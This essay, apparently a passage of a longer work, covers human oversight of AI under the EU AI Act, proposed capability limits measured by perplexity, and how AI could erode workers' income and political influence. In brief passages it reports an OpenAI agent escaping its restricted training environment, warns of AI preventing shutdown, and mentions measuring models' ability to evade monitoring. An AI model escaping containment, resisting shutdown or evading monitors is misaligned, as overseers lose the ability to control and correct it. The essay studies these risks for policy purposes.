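- **Being able to stop the system.** Managers can switch the AI off and decide loans some other way.

A bank can have one of these without the others. For example, the officer who approves every loan may be unable to switch the system off because that authority belongs to managers, who may never look at a loan.

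### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that can put a system in this class, including hiring, exam grading, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing, border control and the courts. Annex I adds AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys. The classification depends on what people use a system for, whatever its ability, so it includes a mediocre program that filters job applications but not a superhuman chess program.

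Most of the duty falls on the provider, the company that supplies the system. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions or performs unexpectedly
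- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Article 14 gives the overseer the power to reject decisions and to stop the system, but in most cases nobody has to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, both would confirm one in a hundred if their mistakes were independent, but the real figure is probably higher because two people looking at the same blurry image will often make the same mistake. EU or national law can waive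 the two-person rule for police, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do great harm.

None of this applies yet. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to postpone them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for the products in Annex I.

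*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticized the draft for putting little emphasis on the overseers' own responsibilities. The final Act goes further by requiring organizations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But if the AI is better than the best people at the task, no training will enable an overseer to check each answer. The overseer could still use test results to learn which inputs the system handles badly, such as handwritten forms, and watch for those.

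### Does oversight protect people or the system?

The best-known case against such rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people can't provide the oversight the policies expect, because they follow bad advice from algorithms and overrule good advice. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. An agency told that its algorithm is unreliable can answer that a person makes the final decision, and it can blame that person if the decision turns out badly.

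Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had sentenced him after considering a commercial program's estimate of his risk of reoffending, although the company kept its formula secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores if the score didn't determine the sentence and the report containing it warned them of its limitations. These safeguards work only if judges can give the right weight to a score without seeing how it was calculated.

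The evidence for Green's first claim is strong. Many of the clinicians and radiologists in the earlier experiments handled AI advice badly despite their expertise. The second claim is harder to test, because nobody knows what agencies would have done if they couldn't have pointed to a human overseer. Some might have dropped their faulty systems, while others might have used them with no person involved.

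Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit that justification to public review. If the AI is very accurate, the evidence might show that human reviewers make its decisions worse. The agency would then have to choose openly between letting the AI decide alone and not using it. That seems better than appointing a reviewer who everyone knows will change nothing.

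### Reasons to keep a person anyway

A person can help the people affected by an AI's decision without being better than the AI at making it. Suppose an AI refuses a woman a benefit because the records show a salary from a job she lost in May. An official who could never match the AI across thousands of cases can still read her dismissal letter and correct the record.

Officials can review decisions more carefully if they review only the ones that people contest. An official with 100 hours to review 10,000 decisions has 36 seconds for each. If people contest only 200 of them, the official has half an hour for each, and the people contesting them may bring new information. But this approach misses errors that the people affected don't know about.

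EU data protection law gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to have a human intervene. An organization might try to avoid this duty by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder by ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

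Accountability is another reason to keep a person in charge. Someone who must answer for a decision has a reason to learn how the system works and to object if it seems unsafe. But holding people accountable is fair only if they have enough information and authority to act. A reviewer with 36 seconds per case has neither, so it makes more sense to hold the managers who chose the system responsible.

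People may also notice that someone is misusing a system. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, justifies oversight partly as protection against misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. An overseer who isn't good at assessing job applicants could still see that a manager is using the hiring program to decide whom to fire. The overseer could also notice that the program had rejected every applicant since Tuesday, and stop it.

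### A limit on how far ahead AI may get

Article 14 does not limit how capable AI may become. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on November 30, 2026, proposes such limits. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at most kinds of thinking.

Altman and Brockman want the leading AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. They would want limits even for AI that shared people's goals, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026,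 *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. This would probably have to depend mostly on better safety methods, because people may not improve enough. Go players got better by studying superhuman programs, but their gains were much smaller than the programs' lead over them.

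The first threshold in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) depends on whether people can still monitor what models do. The essay doesn't specify where the threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

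That is fair insofar as the essay currently forbids nothing. But a company that accepted the principle would have to stop if it couldn't show adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the restricted environment where it was training. The company argues for shared rules because, it says, the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Without such rules, a rival that kept training would gain from OpenAI's caution.

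### Measuring progress by perplexity

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a common measure of how well models predict text. A model is given the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gives every correct next word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

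When the probabilities vary, the formula for *n* words is

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

where *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first correct word, and so on. If three correct words get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/64, the product is 2 × 4 × 64 = 512, and its cube root is again 8. (Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss.

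Pachocki (2026) made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and that later techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. If so, a measure of prediction should track the model's underlying ability better than a test of any particular skill would.

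Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports a fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These must be log-perplexities, since perplexity itself can't go below 1. With natural logarithms, which are standard, they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.2. The difference compounds with every token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, a model at 0.8 gives the correct text about 180 million times the probability that a model at 0.99 does.

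Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If the companies agreed on a log-perplexity limit 0.1 below that of today's best model, OpenAI would reach it in less than eight months at the new rate, compared with about four and a half years at the old one. Safety researchers would have to work much faster to have safeguards ready by then.

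The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted using a small amount of test data.

More basically, perplexity doesn't measure how far AI is ahead of people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even small language models, which could do little else well. By this measure, AI passed people years ago. Companies could still use perplexity to compare one model with the next, but they would have to decide separately what each score means for human control, and they might not know that until they had trained the model. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

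### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees three problems with using loss as a limit.

The measure misses much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems and write code, and loss doesn't register any of this. Kaplan's examples are OpenAI models, with scores on a combined measure of capability from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*:

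| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Similarly, Mowshowitz points out that loss in OpenAI's data differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

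The measure is also easy to game. Kaplan argues that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Even the way a model divides text into tokens affects the score. Suppose a model's total log-loss on a passage is 80. If the passage has 100 tokens, the average is 0.8. If the company used longer tokens, so that the passage had only 80, and the total loss stayed the same, the average would rise to 1.0 and the model would appear to have fallen back to the level of GPT-3.5. Measuring loss per character would prevent this trick, but companies would have others.

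Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching a model to act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could use the time they spend at the limit to find better training methods.

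These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone, but Pachocki hadn't proposed doing so. He wrote of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and he wanted companies to check each other's safety claims. The disagreement is mainly about what else to measure. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two seem more relevant to human control, but they are harder to measure, as METR found when it studied Anthropic's research.

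Kaplan would combine these measures with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company wait for some time after training a new model before using it to develop stronger AI. This would give people a chance to study each model before it helped build the next, even if nobody had found the right metric.

### What governments have written down

On the day Altman and Brockman published their essay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is so far only a proposal and does not bind any other country.

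The United States and China have both endorsed human control of AI, but it is less clear what they agreed to. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account of the talks included the principle that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

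Even a written version would need to define "involved". If a missile is seconds from hitting a ship, an officer may not have time to approve each defensive shot. The officer could decide beforehand when the ship's defense system may fire and at what. Governments could disagree about whether that counts as human involvement or is a violation.

### When nobody can judge the decision

Requiring a person to approve each decision stops working as a check when that person can't tell good decisions from bad ones. If an AI is right 99 percent of the time and the reviewer has no idea which decisions are wrong, approving everything changes nothing, and rejecting 100 decisions at random would, on average, block 99 good ones to prevent one bad one. The reviewer could ask for an explanation, but the experiments on overseeing stronger AI suggest that a persuasive one could make matters worse.

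People can still set goals and limits for an AI far more capable than they are, but they can enforce only some of them. A person who can't follow a chess program's reasoning can still tell it to play for a draw, and a hospital manager who can't evaluate a reorganization plan can still forbid closing the emergency room. Instructions like these work because anyone can see whether the AI has followed them. A goal such as "shorten waiting times without harming patients" is much harder to enforce, because the manager can easily count waiting times but may be unable to tell whether the plan harms patients in ways that take years to appear.

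Of the ways to keep people in charge, stopping the AI requires the least understanding of its decisions. When OpenAI's agent left its restricted environment in September, the company didn't have to judge the quality of the agent's work to know that it shouldn't have left. But someone has to notice the warning sign, and the AI must not be able to prevent the shutdown. Stopping the AI also comes too late if the harm is already irreversible, or if the AI has been making subtle mistakes that nobody recognized.

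To stay in charge of AI, people also need to be able to manage without it. A hospital can switch off its diagnostic AI only if its doctors can still diagnose patients, which is one reason to worry about skill loss. A country whose economy depended on AI would find it much harder to stop using it, whatever its laws allowed. Limits on AI capability could help if they took effect while people still had the skills to work without the most advanced systems.

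## Work, income and influence when human thinking adds little

A country that relied on AI for most of its work would also need to ensure its people had an income. For over a century, about 60 percent of US economic output has gone to workers, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Economists have begun to ask what would happen to that share if AI could do every job better than any person.

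### Comparative advantage

Being worse at everything doesn't by itself put anyone out of work. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi would be foolish to give up football for knitting, so slower knitters keep their customers. In economists' terms, Messi has an absolute advantage in both activities because he is better at both, but the other knitters have a comparative advantage in knitting because they give up less to do it.

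The economics writer Noah Smith applied this to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, republished with clarifications in 2026 on his blog Noahpinion). Suppose that in an hour, a certain amount of computing power could provide either $1,000 worth of medical advice or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, while a human doctor could provide $200 worth of advice. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, it produces $1,000, and the doctor has to find less valuable work. So the doctor keeps the job despite being only a fifth as good at it.

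With enough computing power, the AI could do the engineering and see the patient as well. Smith answers that computing power will always be limited, however much there is, and that people will want more from AI as it makes society richer, so using it for a humble job will always mean giving up something better.

Smith claims only that plentiful, well-paid work is possible. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still collapsed after motor vehicles arrived, because people had more profitable uses for the land and effort that went into keeping them. People need land and energy too, and data centers could raise the price of both. Smith thinks the difficulty of making chips may prevent this, but he favors laws to stop AI from using too much of either.

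### Fifty cents an hour

Having work doesn't ensure a living wage. If $0.50 of computing can do an hour of a translator's work, a client who can rent that computing has no reason to pay the translator $20. The translator can still find work by charging $0.45, but competition keeps the rate from rising much above $0.50. Comparative advantage explains why somebody would hire the translator at that price, but it doesn't make the price enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that no economic law ensures there will be enough jobs or that they will pay above some minimum.

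The limit on the translator's pay has two parts:

hourly pay ≈ price of a unit of computing × units needed to do an hour of the work

At $0.05 a unit and 10 units an hour, the translator's pay is $0.50 an hour. Smith expects the price of computing to hold up, and recent experience supports him. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that the H100, an AI chip, cost more to rent than three years earlier, although better chips had since come out. But better algorithms reduce the number of units needed. If the price doubles while the units needed fall from 10 to 1, the translator's pay drops to $0.10 an hour.

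The translator could also change jobs. If a robot would need 300 units of computing an hour to look after a toddler, a person could earn up to $15 an hour doing it. People would tend to move into the jobs that machines need the most computing to do.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He makes two main assumptions:

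- With enough computing power, AI can do every kind of valuable work, including physical and social work.
- Computing power keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo then divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is essential for growth and probably includes producing food and energy, delivering goods and doing science. If the amount of this work stayed fixed while the economy grew, its value would rise without limit. The economy can grow without supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps, he suggests, academic economics.

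In this model, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, because computing power grows while the supply of people is fixed. Unlike countries that specialize in what they trade, people don't keep any essential jobs entirely to themselves. If only people grew food, food would become more and more valuable as the rest of the economy expanded, until it paid to use AI for farming too.

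After that, an extra worker is worth the computing they save. Take an invented economy in which people work 1,000 hours a day, an hour of anyone's work takes 10 units of computing to replace, and a unit is worth $0.05:

| Units of computing | Hourly pay | Total pay | Income from computing | Labor's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $0.50 | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| 100,000 | $0.50 | $500 | $5,000 | 9% |
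| 1,000,000 | $0.50 | $500 | $50,000 | 1% |

In this example, pay stays constant while everything else grows, so labor's share of income approaches zero. Supplementary work doesn't change this, because employers would automate it if it cost more than the computing needed to replace it. If AI also does scientific research, each unit of computing becomes more productive over time. Restrepo's equations then imply that pay rises, but more slowly than output, so labor's share still approaches zero.

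This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain between 10^16 and 10^18. By those figures, the computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But nobody knows whether an AI needs as many operations as a brain to do the same job, and for some tasks it evidently needs far fewer.

### Would workers be poorer?

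Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before any automation, because a representative group of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what people used to produce. If that output were worth more than their pay in the AI economy, then in a competitive market they would already be doing this.

A wage of $0.50 an hour may leave the translator less poor than it suggests. If $0.50 of computing can replace an hour of anybody's labor, then anything made mostly with labor will also be very cheap. The translator's main problem would be the cost of things that need a lot of land or energy, such as housing and food, if AI makes land and energy scarcer.

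Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if the zone without AI has to compete with the AI economy for such resources. He expects AI to help expand their supply, and calculates that the total of wages and income from land would rise anyway. But someone who rents their home could still be worse off, because the income from land goes to its owners.

In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas people today would be moving from partial to full automation, and it is unclear that they would gain. The three also point out that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

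The average also hides large differences between workers. Restrepo expects pay to adjust gradually if the supply of computing limits automation. If the limit is the invention of new AI abilities, people whose work AI can't yet do may earn a large premium and then lose it suddenly.

### Scarce chips and physical work

Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If chips stopped improving, doubling computing power would double its cost, and many tasks might never be worth automating. The economy could then stay in the first row of the table. That would protect labor's share of income, but it wouldn't help a translator whom $0.50 of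 computing can already replace.

AI may take over physical work later than mental work. Perceiving and handling objects is easy for people but takes machines a lot of computation, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this contrast to Restrepo's model. In a numerical example where physical and mental work matter equally, AI takes over the mental work after about 11.5 years, and labor's share of income falls to one half. The share stays there until about year 92, when AI takes over the physical work too and the share falls to zero.

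These dates depend heavily on the assumption that computing power grows by 22 percent a year. If it doubled every year instead, AI would take over the physical work after about 27 years. In Bara's model, people keep a share permanently only if computing power stops growing or some essential physical work is impossible to automate. Computing power could plausibly stop growing in the long run, but it is hard to believe that any essential physical work is impossible to automate, since a human body already does it with a modest amount of energy.

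### Paying for a person

Some customers will want a person even if a machine does the job better. Chess engines have been unbeatable for years, but Susskind notes that chess is about as popular as ever, because people like to watch other people play. He also thinks people may insist on human judgment in moral decisions, and some of the laws on human control already require it.

The economist Alex Imas, who also works for Google DeepMind, expects in *What will be scarce?* that there will be much more work in which the person is part of what customers pay for. Imas calls this the relational sector. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, because people wanted only so much food and spent their growing incomes on other things. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services cheap, people may similarly spend more on teachers, nurses, restaurants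 and crafts.

He has some evidence for it. The richest fifth of US households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is much higher for eating out, entertainment and education. In an experiment with art prints, being the only copy raised the price people paid for a print by 44 percent if a person had made it, but by just 21 percent if AI had made it.

In the interview with Patel, the economist Phil Trammell disagreed about where the money would go. He said a Mongolian economist of the distant past might have predicted that once machines made yurts, yogurt and transport cheap, people would spend nearly everything on singers. But people invented many new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Patel added that people would buy a lot from the machine economy, but machines wouldn't buy coffee from a human barista.

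Imas accepts that labor's share of income may fall, though not to zero. But even a large relational sector needs customers with money, and if most people earn very little, those customers will mainly be the people who own the computing. Workers such as baristas can't all make a living by serving each other if the money they spend on rent and electricity goes to somebody else.

### Steering AI toward augmentation

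Some researchers want AI to extend what people can do rather than automate all their work. Erik Brynjolfsson made the best-known case for this in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He argued that AI that imitates people makes them easier to replace, so workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. If AI instead lets people do new things, he argued, they remain indispensable and can claim part of the gains. He blamed the current emphasis on automation partly on taxes, which fall more heavily on labor than on capital. He also thought automation was the less ambitious goal, since automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of pottery but no modern medicine.

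Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, propose technical research to support this. They want "white-box agents" that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that people can step in partway through. They also want agents fast enough for conversation, since people can't collaborate with an agent that takes 20 minutes to answer each question.

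AI agents learned to write code that people can read because programmers had published an enormous amount of it. If they hadn't, developers might have trained agents to produce finished programs directly, in a form no person could edit. Unger and Narayanan think such agents would have replaced programmers instead of making them more capable. They want similar records of how people work in law, medicine and science, but acknowledge that companies already collect such records to automate the work.

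The proposal makes good sense while people and AI have different strengths. It is less promising once AI is far better at the task, because seeing each step doesn't make a person able to improve it. Doctors who could read GPT-4's reasoning still scored well below GPT-4 alone. Faster agents would shorten the person's wait, but by the bottleneck formula, the person would still slow the agents down.

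Including a person also has a cost, which the simple argument from comparative advantage leaves out. Suppose a worker saves an employer $0.50 worth of computing an hour, but briefing the worker and checking the results uses $0.20 worth. The worker is worth only $0.30 an hour. If briefing and checking cost $0.60, the employer wouldn't want the worker even for free. Patel and Trammell expect this kind of problem to grow, because companies will organize production around AI agents that work much faster than people, and a human step could slow production or lower the quality of the whole product.

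Steering could still prolong what Kulveit and Hadshar call the cyborg period, and tools that show their work could help people learn. But Brynjolfsson wanted people to keep their bargaining power, and a tool can't give them that if employers get better results without human workers. Keeping people in the work would then take a law or a subsidy, and they would depend on political support instead of on being useful.

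### Jobs in 2026

So far, AI has had much less effect on employment than on mathematics. In June, Imas told Patel that "you really have to squint to see anything happening" in the Yale Budget Lab's analysis of US data. He saw a possible slowdown in the hiring of junior programmers. Smith points out on Noahpinion that more people drive long-distance trucks now than a decade ago.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada, however, found little evidence that AI caused a fall in youth hiring, which also happened in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, November).

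These studies measure what employers have done with systems that still need a lot of human help, so they are weak evidence about what employers would do with AI that needs none.

### Wages, transfers and ownership

If wages stopped supporting most people, their income would have to come from the owners of computing, or they would have to become owners themselves. The main options require different things:

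| Source of income | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Wages | Work that pays enough to live on and still costs less than the computing that could replace it |
| Basic income, paid to everyone | A government that can tax income from AI and is willing to keep paying |
| Negative income tax, which tops up low earnings | The same, plus reliable information about what people earn |
| Shares for everyone, or "universal basic capital" | Money to buy the shares, a good choice of companies, and secure property rights |
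| Computing as a public resource | Public control of computing, or of the income from it, and a fair way to distribute the returns |

Imas told Patel that he worries about relying on basic income, because people who can no longer sell their labor would depend on whoever is in power for their basic needs. A negative income tax sets a floor as soon as it becomes law, but a later government could remove it. He thinks shares are safer in this respect because people would own them. Property rights also depend on the state, but a government might find it politically harder to confiscate shares than to cut a payment.

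Shares take time to produce an income, and someone has to choose which ones to buy. Patel asked what would happen if the fund bought shares in Anthropic but an unknown robotics company took over the market. A fund could spread its holdings widely, but it might still miss companies that are private or don't exist yet. Trammell pointed out that a government could use a broad consumption tax to buy shares for everyone, without seizing any particular company.

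Suppose workers in the economy from the earlier table jointly own 10 percent of the computing. In the first row, this adds $0.05 to each hour's pay of $0.50. In the last row, it adds $5. Shared ownership would therefore do little for people who lose their jobs early on, and they would need transfers. But it could eventually be worth far more than workers' wages. Buying the 10 percent would also be cheaper before the computing became so valuable.

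### When institutions no longer need people

All these arrangements except wages depend on a government continuing to serve people whose work it doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would, arguing that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems needed people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also by being necessary to them.

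A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. A ruler who needs soldiers and police has to avoid giving orders they would refuse. Governments that get most of their money from oil depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. If a government could tax AI companies and use AI for administration and security, it would need its citizens' cooperation even less.

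In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose control of the economy without any AI rebelling or anyone planning to seize power. Companies hand decisions to AI because competitors that do so make more money, and governments do the same to keep up with other countries. Each decision may be sensible by itself, and people may even get richer for a while. But they would control a shrinking share of the economy, and might eventually lose land, energy or food to competing uses.

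Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy institution to correct the others, for example by having the state redistribute income, only moves the problem. People who live on government payments depend completely on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Companies that grow rich from AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

The historical part of this argument is plausible but incomplete. Norway is rich in oil and still a democracy, which suggests that institutions already established can survive when a government stops depending on its taxpayers. Most rich countries also pay pensions to people who have stopped working. But pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to retire, and neither example involves a state that could function without the contributions of nearly all its people.

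### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, accepts that people's wages may disappear but disputes that this would disempower humanity as a whole. People own the companies and the chips, so the income from AI would go to people. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. A few people would probably end up with enormous power, which would be bad for everyone else.

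The notes also raise the question of why the people at the top would let themselves lose control. Only a few governments and companies lead in AI. If their AI systems were honest and followed instructions, the systems could warn these leaders where events were heading and help them reach an agreement. The notes suggest that letting AI make many decisions could then be good for people, because AI might decide better than they do.

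This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but only if AI is trustworthy, and current evidence doesn't justify assuming that. It is much less reassuring for people who aren't owners, because someone with no shares and no saleable skills is in much the same position whether a hundred owners control the economy or nobody does. For most people, similar precautions make sense under both accounts, such as owning part of the computing power and keeping a political voice.

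Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual accounts for a different reason. He says they describe a society sliding toward disaster with little resistance, and include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. But people organize, and they act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a major social conflict before the AI arrives.

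Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but think companies and governments would have strong reasons to resist. The outlook in the notes on the Alignment Forum is more hopeful, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. But slow losses can attract less help than sudden ones. Imas told Patel that a rise in unemployment of 2 or 3 percent becomes a national emergency if it happens quickly. By contrast, US telephone operators lost their work to machines over about 20 years, and many of them ended up in lower-paid jobs.

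People would also have less leverage the longer they waited. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and an employer who can replace them for $0.50 an hour can let them stay out. Votes might remain effective for longer, if governments still respected them. The best time to secure a share of the computing, or legal protection for people who don't own any, would therefore be while employers and governments still need people's work, though many voters may not see the urgency by then.
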